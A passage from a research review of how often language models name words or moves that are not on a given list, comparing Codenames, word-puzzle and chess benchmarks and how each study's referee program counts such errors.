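The maker seems to matter at least as much as the licence. Three Qwen models account for 49 of the 91 affected games in the open-weight group, or 12.6% of the games they played. The other six open-weight models have 42 in 780, or 5.4%. The commercial Qwen-Max, at 15.4%, is much closer to the open-weight Qwen models than to GPT-4o. Alibaba's training could explain this, as could a poor fit between the models and these prompts. One of the three, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, is specialised for programming, which makes it an odd representative of open-weight models at a word game.

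Size doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model invented words in ten games, the 70-billion model in four and the 405-billion model in twelve. Hakimov and colleagues observe that larger models generally play better, but the largest Llama did worse overall than the middle one, which they attribute to its inventing targets and guessing too many words. The sizes of the commercial models aren't public, so outsiders can't compare models of equal size across the two groups.

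Reasoning training is a more likely explanation. The two models that never invented a word, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are both reasoning models, and R1 is open-weight. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which invented words in twelve games. A difference of twelve games to none in 130 is very unlikely to be chance. R1 took almost two minutes per answer, though, compared with two seconds for V3.

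The reasoning model R1 still broke other instructions, leaving out a required tag such as "GUESS:" in 14 games and adding unwanted text in three. Reasoning also doesn't account for the whole difference between the groups. Without the two reasoning models, the rate is 3.6% for the commercial group (14 of 390 games) and 8.8% for the open-weight group (91 of 1,040).

Hosting may also affect how often a model invents words. A company that serves its own model controls the software that runs it, whereas other people may run an open-weight model in a compressed form or with slightly wrong settings. Hakimov and colleagues ran six of the open-weight models on their own hardware and reached the other three through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. The six invented words in 8.6% of games and the three in 6.2%. These rates give no sign that OpenRouter caused the errors, but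 the two groups contain different models, so settling the question would require running the same model on several hosts.

#### What a count of zero means

A model with a zero in the table may still invent words occasionally. If its true chance of inventing a word in a game is *p*, its chance of playing 130 games without doing so is (1 − *p*)^130. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%, so o3-mini's zero is compatible with any rate up to about that. At 2.3%, a service that ran a thousand tasks a day, each as long as a Codenames game, would see invented items in about 23 of them.

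The uncertainty is larger for DeepSeek-R1 because the GameMaster aborted 19 of its games for other reasons, and no one knows what R1 would have written on later turns.

### Errors that the counts miss

Stopping a game at the first broken rule leaves out any later errors, especially for the models that break rules most often. Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case, with ten games ended by invented words and another 52 by other problems. Some of those 52 games might have produced an invented word if they had run a turn or two longer.

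Leaving out the games that ended early for another reason raises the rate for the nine open-weight models from 7.8% to 9.5%, while the rate for the four commercial models stays at 2.7%. This rough correction probably goes too far, because the excluded games contained some turns without an invented word. The published rates therefore probably understate the difference between the groups slightly. Stephenson and colleagues at least partly avoid this problem by asking the model again after an invalid guess.

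An error's category also depends on how the program reads the answer. In the game where Llama-3.3-70B remarked that "hand is not in the list but related words are", the GameMaster counted the remark as a sixth guess and aborted the game because the limit was five.

That game is one of the three in which Llama-3.3-70B was counted as giving a wrong number of guesses, but it could easily have been classified differently. The remark was itself an error, because the prompt had forbidden such text. If the limit had been six, the answer would have passed the count, and a program checking each item against the board might have counted the remark as an invented guess. If the program had ignored remarks, the five real guesses would have been legal.

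In 13 other games, Llama-3.3-70B made its most common error, copying the clue as its guess. Here it correctly wrote that the clue was not available, but it lost the game for including that remark. The model had only two invented targets and two invented guesses, so reclassifying one game would change its total by a quarter.

The same concern applies to DeepSeek-R1's missing tags. A more lenient referee could have read those answers without the tag and let the games continue. R1 would then have finished more games and had more opportunities to invent a word.

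### Later Codenames scores

The makers of the fourteen models have since released much stronger ones. The Codenames program belongs to clembench, a collection of language games for testing models. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes how clembench's public leaderboard has tracked new models since 2023. The leaderboard condenses the results into the clemscore, which is the share of games completed multiplied by the quality of play in those games. A low score can come from invented words, other broken rules or losing, and the score alone doesn't show which.

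More recent Codenames results have the same limitation. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on fourteen games in 30 languages, with 35 games of Codenames per language. Eight of the models had these English Codenames scores:

| Model | Type | Codenames clemscore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | commercial | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | commercial | 55 |
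| Gemma-4-26B | open | 40 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 26 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | open | 23 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | open | 14 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | open | 11 |

These figures don't separate invented words from other errors. GPT-5.4's score of 86 corresponds to winning 30 of 35 games, so invented words could have ended at most five of its games, and perhaps none. For the other models, this limit is too high to be useful.

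The commercial models are again ahead, but the 2026 scores aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the later experiment used fewer boards and a temperature of 1, at which a model sometimes writes a less probable word. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once and warn against reading much into small differences. They also acknowledge that commercial and open-weight models differ in scale. Scale can't fully explain the gap, though, because Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, scored well below the much smaller Gemma-4-26B at Codenames.

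In a few combinations of game and language, models completed almost no games. Hakimov and colleagues attribute this to how the program parsed the answers rather than to the models' abilities.

In *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, Li (2026) trained a small model on the clembench games and likewise reported completed games and quality of play, but not the number of invented Codenames words. The data for such a count may already exist. Schlangen and colleagues say that the project publishes the transcripts of its benchmark runs, which totaled more than three gigabytes by mid-2025. A program could compare every target and guess in the transcripts with the board at that moment to separate invented words from stale ones, a distinction the 2025 categories leave unclear.

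## Codenames studies that retry, skip or exclude invalid guesses

When a program ends the game at the first invalid guess, an invented word appears in the results as an aborted game. Other Codenames programs let play continue, and may ask the model for another word, skip the rest of its turn, or consider only listed words from the start. Their published results contain few or no invented words, even when the models wrote some.

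### Asking the model again

Stephenson and colleagues (revised version in *IEEE Transactions on Games*, 2025) ask the field operative for one word at a time. After ten invalid answers in a row, the program picks a word at random. They ran 3,400 games with language models, some with a single team and some with two. They report wins, turns, losses to the assassin and the average number of guesses, but not how many answers the program rejected. They describe invalid answers as fairly rare and say the models corrected most of them when asked again. Field operatives reached the limit of ten only a handful of times.

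How often a model fails ten times in a row is a poor guide to how often it fails once. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being invalid, ten failures in a row would happen once in ten billion guesses. The 3,400 games contained tens of thousands of guesses, so even five such runs would require about 40% of all answers to be invalid. That doesn't fit with "fairly rare", so one failure must make the next much more likely.

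Stephenson and colleagues describe a case in which Llama-3.1-70B received the clue "transparent" with the number 2 and guessed "ice", which wasn't on the board. When the program asked for another word, the model replied that ice was not an option but that snow was somewhat transparent. The program accepts only a single word, so it rejected the sentence, and the model kept rephrasing it. Stephenson and colleagues suspect that the model was imitating its earlier answers, which were still in its context.

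The first answer in this loop was an invented word, "ice". The later answers correctly ruled it out but broke the format rule. Stephenson and colleagues don't say whether "snow" was on the board. If it was, the model found a legal word on its second attempt but never wrote it in the required format. A tally of invalid guesses would include every round of the loop, although the model invented at most two words.

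OpenAI's o1-mini sometimes answered "yes" or "no" when the program asked for a guess. After each correct guess, the program first asks whether the operative wants to continue, and the model must answer "yes" or "no". It then shows the remaining words and asks for the next guess. The repeated "yes" or "no" is off-list, but the model was probably still answering the previous question.

After ten failures, the program substitutes a random legal guess, so the invented word does not appear in the record of play. On a full board, the random guess has a 9 in 25 chance of being right for the starting team and a 1 in 25 chance of hitting the assassin. A model that often reached the limit would look like a weak player instead of one that names unlisted words.

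Stephenson and colleagues state that their public repository holds the prompts and the models' responses, so someone could count how often the first answer to each request was not on the board. Those answers would need to be sorted by hand or by a careful program, because a sentence about snow, a stray "yes" and an invented board word all trigger the same retry.

The design also prevents the spymaster from inventing target words, because the spymaster sends a clue and a number but never lists its targets. About half the invented words that Hakimov and colleagues counted came from such lists.

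### Leaving models out

Stephenson and colleagues began with twelve language models and reported results for six. In preliminary tests the others gave so many invalid clues and guesses that their games often turned into random play, since the program was choosing words for them. The exclusions fell unevenly:

| | Kept | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
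| Open-weight | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-medium, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B |

Excluding models that give invalid answers is sensible in a study of how well models play Codenames, because random picks don't measure a model's skill. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants an error rate. Stephenson and colleagues removed models for giving invalid answers, so the remaining models will give fewer of them than the original twelve did, and "fairly rare" describes only the remaining models.

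The exclusions also distort any comparison between commercial and open-weight models, because they removed two of seven commercial models and four of five open-weight ones. In the study by Hakimov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B, the one open-weight model that Stephenson and colleagues kept, invented words in 3.1% of its games, close to the commercial models' 2.7%. If Hakimov and colleagues had also kept only that open-weight model, the difference between the groups would have almost disappeared.

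The size of the bias in the retry study is unknown. A small model that always answers in full sentences fails the same check as one that invents words, and Stephenson and colleagues don't separate the two failures, so some of the six excluded models may have invented very few words.

### Skipping the turn

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of games, from the MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which were language models with any prompts and software the teams had built around them. The agents played four different games, including Codenames, which had 6,482 matches with two agents on each side. They played 5,603 of these matches in an open first stage from July to October 2025 and 879 in a final stage that ended in November.

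Most of the published errors were illegal clues, usually ones that repeated or contained a word on the board. This is close to the opposite of inventing an item, because the spymaster used a listed word where the rules required an unlisted one. In the first stage, 85.4% of Codenames games contained an error. That figure includes 200 games that ran out of turns, and illegal clues alone ended 81.8% of games. In the final stage, 38.6% of games (339 of 879) contained an error, and all 339 errors were illegal clues.

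The fall between the stages doesn't show that the same agents learned to follow the rules. Part of it may come from selection, as in the retry study, because only qualified teams reached the final and the number of agents playing Codenames dropped from 177 to 52. The prompt also changed. At the end of July it did not include the ban on clues containing board words, although breaking that ban ended the game. The sample prompt that Wang and colleagues reproduce from 4 August does include it.

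Invented guesses are missing from these figures because of how the program treats them. An operative must write an unrevealed board word in square brackets, or pass. According to the appendix on invalid actions, an illegal clue ends the game, while after any other malformed action in Codenames the team loses its turn and gets no second attempt. Wang and colleagues note there that these rules cover more kinds of error than their tables do, and that all the recorded Codenames errors are illegal clues.

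In their sample transcript, the red spymaster gave the clue "metal" with the number 3, and the operative correctly guessed "brass" and "plant". The program then announced that the operative had not provided a valid guess and skipped the rest of the turn. The announcement doesn't include the rejected answer, which could have been an invented word, a stale item or a board word in the wrong format. Under these rules, a guess of "orange" on the fruit board would have ended the team's turn without being counted in the error table. The 61.4% of final-stage games that Wang and colleagues class as clean could therefore contain uncounted invented guesses.

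Two other games in the competition show how much such totals depend on the program. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, the error rate was zero across 7,556 games. The program replaced every invalid decision with "cooperate", and Wang and colleagues call the zero partly an artefact of this rule. In Secret Mafia, a game about finding hidden culprits, the tables include some errors that didn't end the game, such as 45 attempts in the final stage to protect a player who was already out, the equivalent of guessing a stale item.

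### What the competition logs could reveal

Wang and colleagues released the logs of all the games. The logs contain the text each agent received and its literal answer at every turn, including invalid answers. Because the operative's text includes the current board, a program could sort the failed guesses into invented words, stale items, copied clues, variants and format errors.

The sorting would take some care, because an operative can choose listed words but format them incorrectly. In one logged game the operative answered the clue "rank" with several paragraphs that ended in a numbered list of three board words. It put only the clue in square brackets, so a simple program would record the guess as a copied clue. In another game an operative put three board words inside a single pair of brackets.

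Skipping an invalid free-text guess has advantages over the other two ways of handling it. The game continues, so researchers can check the logs to see whether the same agent repeats the error on later turns, which they can't do if the game is aborted. The model also gets no immediate retry, so each request produces one answer and a loop like the one about snow can't inflate the count. But illegal clues still end many games early, and an agent whose teammate gives one on the first turn never gets to guess. The fairest measure would therefore be the share of guesses that are invented, rather than the share of games that contain an invented guess.

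The competition also had two divisions, one for open-weight models of up to about nine billion parameters and one without restrictions. Comparing invented guesses between the divisions would not cleanly separate open-weight from commercial models, because open-weight models could enter both. The team In2AI trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on the games and entered it in both divisions, where it came first in the combined ranking for Codenames and two other games. The released data also have no column for the division, so an analyst would have to match agents to divisions by name.

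Pairs of entries from the same team would give a more controlled comparison. RLGaming entered Llama-3.1-8B in the small-model division and OpenAI's commercial GPT-5 in the unrestricted one. But the team fine-tuned Llama on game records and only prompted GPT-5, so the two would differ in more than size and access. The samples are also small. RLGaming's small model played 69 final-stage games of Codenames, and with roles assigned at random it would have been the operative in about half of them. If it invented a word in 5% of those games, the logs would contain one or two cases.

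An agent's software can also catch an error before the game program receives it. The team STARS, for instance, had its agent write and run code to check a move before submitting it. A low error rate for such an agent would reflect the whole system, and the underlying model might still invent words often.

Some agents in the first-stage logs are named after ordinary models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models also played in the experiment by Hakimov and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-7B invented ten guesses and Gemini none. Counting these agents' invented guesses in the competition would show whether the difference persists with another prompt and referee program, which would help separate a model's own tendency to invent words from the effects of a particular set-up.

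### Scoring only the listed words

Some experiments do not let the operative write its own answer. In *Communicate to Play* (2024), a study of Codenames players from different cultures, the operative is a Llama 2 model. Its prompt contains the words and the clue and ends just before the answer. The researchers then calculate the probability that each listed word comes next. On the fruit board, a model might give "orange" a probability of 60% and "apple" 10%, but this method would leave out "orange" because it is not on the board.

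The same calculation could give some indication of what the model would have written. If the probabilities of all the listed words add up to 30%, the model would continue with something else 70% of the time. That 70% isn't the rate of invention, because it includes harmless continuations such as a quotation mark before a listed word.

The table compares the designs.

| Study | After an invalid guess | Errors that the published results can reveal |
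|---|---|---|
| Hakimov and colleagues | the program ends the game | the first broken rule in each game, including invented targets and guesses |
| Stephenson and colleagues, six models kept | the program asks again, then picks a board word at random after ten failures | runs of ten failures; single invalid guesses only through the saved responses |
| Stephenson and colleagues, six models left out | after repeated failures in preliminary tests, the researchers drop the model | none that can be counted |
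| *MINDGAMES* | the program skips the rest of the turn | illegal clues; invalid guesses only through the logs |
| *Communicate to Play* | no invalid guess can occur | wrong choices among the listed words |

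## Tests in other word puzzles and in chess

Language models also choose unlisted items in games other than Codenames. Chess provides the clearest counts, because several studies print the legal moves in the prompt and check each answer against them. In one such test from October 2026, all eight models that wrote their own answers named some illegal moves, at rates from 0.2% to 9.0%. Word puzzles resemble Codenames more closely, but published results either omit unlisted words or count them together with other failures.

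### Sorting sixteen words into groups

In Connections, a daily *New York Times* puzzle, the player must sort a grid of 16 words into four groups of four, such as the fish "bass", "flounder", "salmon" and "trout". A model that put "tuna" in that group when it wasn't in the grid would make the same error as the model that guessed "orange" on the fruit board.

*Missed Connections* (Todd, Merino and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on 250 of these puzzles. The models named one group at a time, and the program printed the remaining words again after each guess. A guess with a word from outside the puzzle counted as invalid. The model could try again, but after five invalid guesses the puzzle ended as unsolved. GPT-4 Turbo solved 29% of the puzzles, or 39% when prompted to reason step by step. The paper doesn't report how many guesses were invalid, so a puzzle could have gone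 unsolved because of wrong groups or invented words.

The retry message would complicate any such count. It told the model that its answer "wasn't formatted correctly", even if the only problem was a word from outside the grid. A model that repeated the word hadn't necessarily ignored a correction, because the message didn't identify the error.

Todd and colleagues also tested a simpler program that ranks all 1,820 possible groups of four by how similar their words are in meaning, so it can't guess an unlisted word. It solved 11.6% of the puzzles, compared with 6.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Invalid guesses may account for some of that difference, but the scores don't show how much.

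*LLMs as Method Actors* (Doyle, 2024) excluded invalid guesses from its results. The software accepted a guess only if it consisted of four remaining words and did not repeat a failed guess. Otherwise it discarded the guess and asked for a new one. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved all 100 puzzles when it could guess one group at a time, but it could have named any number of unlisted words along the way. In the basic set-up for GPT-4o, a second request extracted the guess from the model's first answer, so an unlisted word could have entered at either step.

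### Chaining words from a list of 500

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer list. The model and a program take turns naming words from a list of 500 in the first prompt, and each word must begin with the last letter of the one before. Unlike the Codenames prompts of Hakimov and colleagues, this prompt warns the model that a player who names an unlisted word, repeats a word or uses the wrong first letter loses immediately.

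The first-letter rule could lead a model to play unlisted words. In one sample game, the program played "topaz", so the model had to play a word beginning with "z". A random list of 500 English words probably has only one or two of those, while a model can produce dozens.

Badola and colleagues ran 400 games per model but did not break the losses down by rule. The average game length gives only a rough upper limit on how often each model broke any rule. Out of a possible 20 turns, GPT-4o's games lasted 5.1 on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 9.3. Each game can contain at most one violation by the model, so if a turn is one answer, GPT-4o broke a rule in at most about 20% of its answers and the other two in at most about 11%. The true rates may be much lower, because a game also ends without a loss when no listed word fits.

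### Choosing a chess move from a printed list

A chess position often has around 30 legal moves. If the prompt lists them, any other move is an off-list output in the same sense as an unlisted Codenames word.

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Liu and colleagues who wrote *HalluWorld*, had thirteen models play more than 800 games of chess. They counted illegal moves separately from answers that the program could not read. When the prompt listed the legal moves, 0.5% of DeepSeek-V3's attempts were illegal, compared with 1.6% of GPT-4.1's, 3.6% of those by the open-weight Qwen3-235B, and 43.5% of those by the small programming model Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct.

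Counting unreadable answers and illegal moves separately matters for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unreadable answers in 31.8% of its attempts but illegal moves in only 0.5%. A combined count would make it look like one of the worst models at choosing from a list, although its main problem was the answer format.

Either failure could make a model lose the game if it used up its retries. Liu and colleagues included a player that picks legal moves at random. It ranked above several language models and won 91 games, 87 of them because its opponent failed to produce a legal move.

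In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a model can request the board or a list of legal moves before it moves. Some models requested the list and then chose a move that wasn't on it. Illegal moves of all kinds made up 37.9% of the mistakes. The rest were answers in which the program found no recognisable action.

Newer models still make this error. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave models 559 chess puzzles with the position and every legal move in the prompt. The table shows the models' results with a basic instruction. Length is in tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

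| Model | Type | Illegal moves | Puzzles solved | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | commercial | 0.2% | 55.4% | 944 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | commercial | 0.5% | 31.7% | 1,529 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | open | 0.6% | 8.5% | 15 |
| GPT-4o Mini | commercial | 1.1% | 5.8% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 1.3% | 14.5% | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | commercial | 2.5% | 11.6% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | commercial | 4.9% | 26.3% | 14 |
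| Muse Spark 1.2 | commercial | 9.0% | 31.9% | 8,227 |

Choosing a listed move is a different skill from choosing a good one. Muse Spark solved more than five times as many puzzles as GPT-4o Mini but gave illegal moves about eight times as often. A ninth model, Jev 1.13, doesn't write text and can only select one of the legal moves, so it never made an illegal move, but it solved only 7.3% of the puzzles.

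Lesort and colleagues point out that some of the illegal moves in the table may be formatting errors. A model that picks a listed move but writes it incorrectly makes the same kind of mistake as one that guesses "spoons" when the listed word is "spoon".

### Removing the list

Liu and colleagues also tested models on the same 1,000 positions with and without the legal moves. The prompt either described the current board or, in the blindfold version, gave only the moves played so far, so the model had to work out the position. The table gives the share of answers that were not legal moves, calculated from the published legal-move rates.

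| Model | Board and list | Board only | Past moves and list | Past moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% | 28.4% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4% | 31.6% | 1.8% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.2% | 35.8% | 3.9% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.0% | 17.5% | 5.3% | 55.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking (reasoning) | 0.2% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 56.4% |
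| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.6% | 14.5% | 1.3% | 31.3% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 13.1% |

Every model did better when given a list of legal moves, whether or not it could see the board. With the list, even models playing blindfold gave a legal move at least 94% of the time. This supports the argument that reading a list is enough to avoid unlisted items, since a model can copy a move from the list without a picture of the board.

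An illegal move is an invented item in the strict sense only when the model has been given the list of legal moves. Without the list, the model has to derive the legal moves from the position and the rules of chess, so it may err through ignorance or miscalculation. A model can get better at deriving legal moves while getting worse at keeping to a list. Further training on chess cut the small model Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 90.2% to 12.4% when it had only the board, but raised it from 3.8% to 7.1% when the prompt included the list.

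Illegal-move rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the prompt contained. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports illegal moves in 74.7% of positions for GPT-3.5, 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5. All three models failed in at least 70% of positions unlike those in their training data, which suggests that they relied partly on familiar patterns. These illegal-move rates are similar to the ChessArena results when the prompt had no list of legal moves, and far higher than those in the 2026 puzzle test, which included a list.

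Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform where models compete at games, also doesn't give models a list of legal moves. Each model receives the current position and all previous moves (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, *Game Arena*, 2026). After an illegal move, the model receives only a notice that the move is invalid. It has three retries, and a fourth failure loses the game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished with a rating of 1325, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 122.

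These ratings can hide many illegal moves. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of being illegal, a model would fail four times in a row about once in 10,000 moves. Assuming 40 moves per game, it would forfeit only about 0.4% of its games. If the chance were 30%, it would forfeit about 28%. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore track retries, which they call "rethinks", as a separate measure of reliability.

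Kolasani and colleagues measured how access to a list of legal moves affects models' results against an opponent that plays at random. They scored a win as one point and a draw as half. When they removed the option to request the list, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, and o4-mini's from 95.0% to 86.7%. Putting the board and list in the prompt, instead of making the models ask for them, raised the scores from 61.7% to 71.7% and from 73.3% to 96.7%. The scores reflect both legality and quality of play, but they suggest that models benefit from having the list in the prompt when they choose a move.

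### Playing from memory

Hiding the board had opposite effects on reasoning and non-reasoning models. When Liu and colleagues withheld both the board and the list, DeepSeek-R1's failure rate rose from 17.5% to 55.4%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 31.6% to 22.7%.

The models' written answers suggest an explanation. The reasoning models tried to reconstruct the whole position from the past moves and usually failed. In a separate test of 100 positions, DeepSeek-R1 reconstructed the board correctly 5% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking 1%. GPT-4.1 instead often moved the piece it had moved last. In one game it had just moved a bishop to h3, so it moved the piece on h3 again. The last piece a model moved is still there unless the opponent has just captured it, so a model can often find a legal move this way without knowing the rest of the board.

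A low rate of illegal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the position. In Codenames, a model could similarly avoid invented words by always choosing the first word on the board.

### Pieces that are not there

Some illegal chess moves involve a piece that doesn't exist, which makes them more like invented Codenames words. Two error messages that Kolasani and colleagues reproduce show the difference. In one position, Black tried to move a piece from b6 to c5, but the only piece on b6 was a white knight. In the other, Black tried to move a pawn diagonally from d5 to e4. The pawn was real, but pawns can move diagonally only to capture, and e4 was empty. The model may have treated e4 as occupied by a white piece or misapplied the rule.

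Kolasani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both group moves of pieces the player doesn't have with other illegal moves in their published categories. Where moves are written as a starting square and a destination, a program could easily separate them by checking whether the player had a piece on the starting square.

A second ChessArena test gives an indirect estimate. Liu and colleagues asked 200 questions about what stood on a given square and where it could legally move. Some of the squares were empty or held an opponent's piece. GPT-4.1 identified the contents of the square 98.0% of the time, but only 89.3% of the moves it listed were legal. This suggests most of its illegal moves come from mistakes about how pieces on the board can move. DeepSeek-R1 identified every square's contents correctly.

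Qwen3-8B identified only 36.0% of the squares correctly, making 128 errors in 200 questions. Only 56 questions concerned empty squares or the opponent's pieces, so the model got at least half (72) of the 144 questions about its own pieces wrong. A model that misreads the board this often will probably try to move pieces that aren't there.

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied what models write about chess rather than how they play it. They gave six models 325 positions, each with a move to explain, and split the explanations into small claims. A language model then checked each claim using chess software.

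| Model | Type | False claims without tools | False claims with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | commercial | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | commercial | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | commercial | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | open | 44.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | open | 55.5% | not tested |

Most of the open-weight models' false claims were illegal continuations or errors about the current board, such as placing a piece on the wrong square. The commercial models rarely misread the current board, but without tools they still made errors when describing play several moves ahead. Hebbar and colleagues ran both Qwen models with reasoning turned off, which may have made those models look worse.

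Tools that let models look up squares and check whether moves were legal mostly removed errors about where pieces stood, even though the prompt already contained the full position. The notation may be one reason for these errors. It compresses each row of the board into a short code, with numbers for runs of empty squares, so a model has to count to find out what is on a particular square, whereas it can read the words on a Codenames board directly.

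A claim that there is a bishop on an empty square is a hallucination even under the narrow definition because, unlike an illegal move, it is a false statement about the board.

### Longer lists and longer games

There is some evidence that longer lists cause more errors, but it is weak. In the ChessArena games, models gave illegal moves in 4.8% of attempts when they had more than 30 legal moves, and in 2.1% to 2.8% when they had fewer. But these figures combine games with and without a printed list, and positions with many legal moves also tend to be more complicated.

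Other board games show a similar pattern. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a model lost the game if it made ten illegal moves in a row. No model lost this way at tic-tac-toe, but some did at chess. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested models on Ludo, a race game with dice. Qwen2.5-7B, the model from the fruit game, made illegal moves about 40% of the time overall. It made none when it rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already in play. These comparisons change the rules along with the number of choices, so neither isolates the effect of list length. A cleaner test would keep the word-chaining game and vary only the length of the list, for example from 50 words to 500.

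Longer games seem to cause more errors mainly when a model has to keep track of the changes itself. Across all ChessArena games, illegal moves fell from 5.4% of attempts in the earliest stage to 1.8% in the latest. Liu and colleagues attribute this to simpler endgames, but the drop is probably also partly due to error-prone models losing early. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, which made by far the most illegal moves when given a list of legal moves, lost after four moves on average, so it rarely reached the later stages.

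In the blindfold test without a list, reasoning models failed more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1's conversations averaged 72 turns when it found a legal move and 112 when it didn't. For GPT-4.1, both averages were 94, as expected if it relied on the most recent moves. Word chaining falls between these cases because the list stays the same but the model has to remember which words the players have used.

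### Reasoning and open-weight models

When the board is visible, reasoning models usually choose legal moves more reliably than non-reasoning models. In *LLM CHESS*, reasoning models lost 24.4% of their games on average because they failed to follow instructions, compared with 71.9% for non-reasoning models. But GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, lost no games this way, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 60%. In ChessArena, when R1 was given a list of legal moves, 30.8% of its attempts were unreadable and 1.4% were illegal. As in Codenames, R1's weakness seems to be the answer format rather than the choice of items.

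Writing more before answering doesn't always help. Muse Spark wrote by far the longest answers in the 2026 puzzle test and had the highest rate of illegal moves. In ChessArena, Qwen3-235B failed to give a listed move 10.2% of the time when it could reason first and 4.1% when it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with reasoning, failing 6.6% of the time with it and 19.4% without it.

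The gap between commercial and open-weight models is also less consistent than in Codenames. Among the non-reasoning models in the ChessArena table, the commercial ones failed less often when they had both the board and the list. Among the reasoning models, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest failure rate. In the 2026 puzzle test, both open-weight models named fewer illegal moves than half of the commercial ones. Two models are too few to be conclusive, but their results give no sign that current open-weight models are worse at choosing from a printed list. They may still be worse at reading a position, since DeepSeek V4 Pro without tools made more false claims about chess than any of the three commercial models.

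## What internal measurements and memory-list experiments suggest about the cause

The counts from Codenames and chess show how often models name unlisted items, but not why. A model choosing a board word may combine two signals, one favouring words it can copy from the prompt and the other favouring words associated with the clue. It would then name an unlisted word when that word's association with the clue is strong and the copying signal is weak. This account is more promising than the statistical theory of hallucination, which explains false facts by gaps in what a model has learned, because here the whole list is in the prompt. Researchers have found evidence of both signals in other tasks, but no study has traced an invented Codenames guess inside a model.

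### How an unlisted word can win

A language model gives each possible continuation a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the clue is "fish", and "carp" is on the board but "trout" is not. Let a word's score be the strength of its association with the clue, plus a bonus if the model can copy the word from the board. If *c* is the score of "carp" and *t* that of "trout", and these are the only two candidates, the probability of "trout" at a temperature of 1 is

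e^*t* / (e^*t* + e^*c*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*c* − *t*)).

The numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

| Copying signal | Score of "carp" | Score of "trout" | Chance of "trout" at temperature 1 | Choice at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 | 12% | carp |
| weak | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 | 73% | trout |

At temperature 0, the model always picks the word with the higher score, so the 12% chance of "trout" becomes 0% and the 73% chance becomes 100%. The choice flips when the bonus drops below 2, the difference between the two associations. Hakimov and colleagues ran their Codenames experiment at temperature 0, so on this account, whenever a model invented a word, that word must have outscored every listed one.

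Other unlisted fish matter only at higher temperatures. If three of them each scored 5 against 7 for "carp", the model would choose one of the three 29% of the time at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it would still choose "carp".

The account also suggests that models will invent words more often when a clue's number is too high, or when the team has already found the words that fit best. In the fruit game, no remaining word fitted the clue once the model had guessed "apple". If the best remaining word had an association of 0 and "orange" had 5, a bonus of 4 for the remaining word would still leave "orange" ahead. The published Codenames counts don't separate errors by these conditions.

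### Heads that copy from the prompt

The evidence for a copying signal comes from attention heads, small components that weight the earlier pieces of text at each step and pass on information from those with the highest weights. Induction heads find an earlier passage that matches the current one and copy what came next. Retrieval heads copy information needed to answer the current question. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that the two kinds need not be the same heads.

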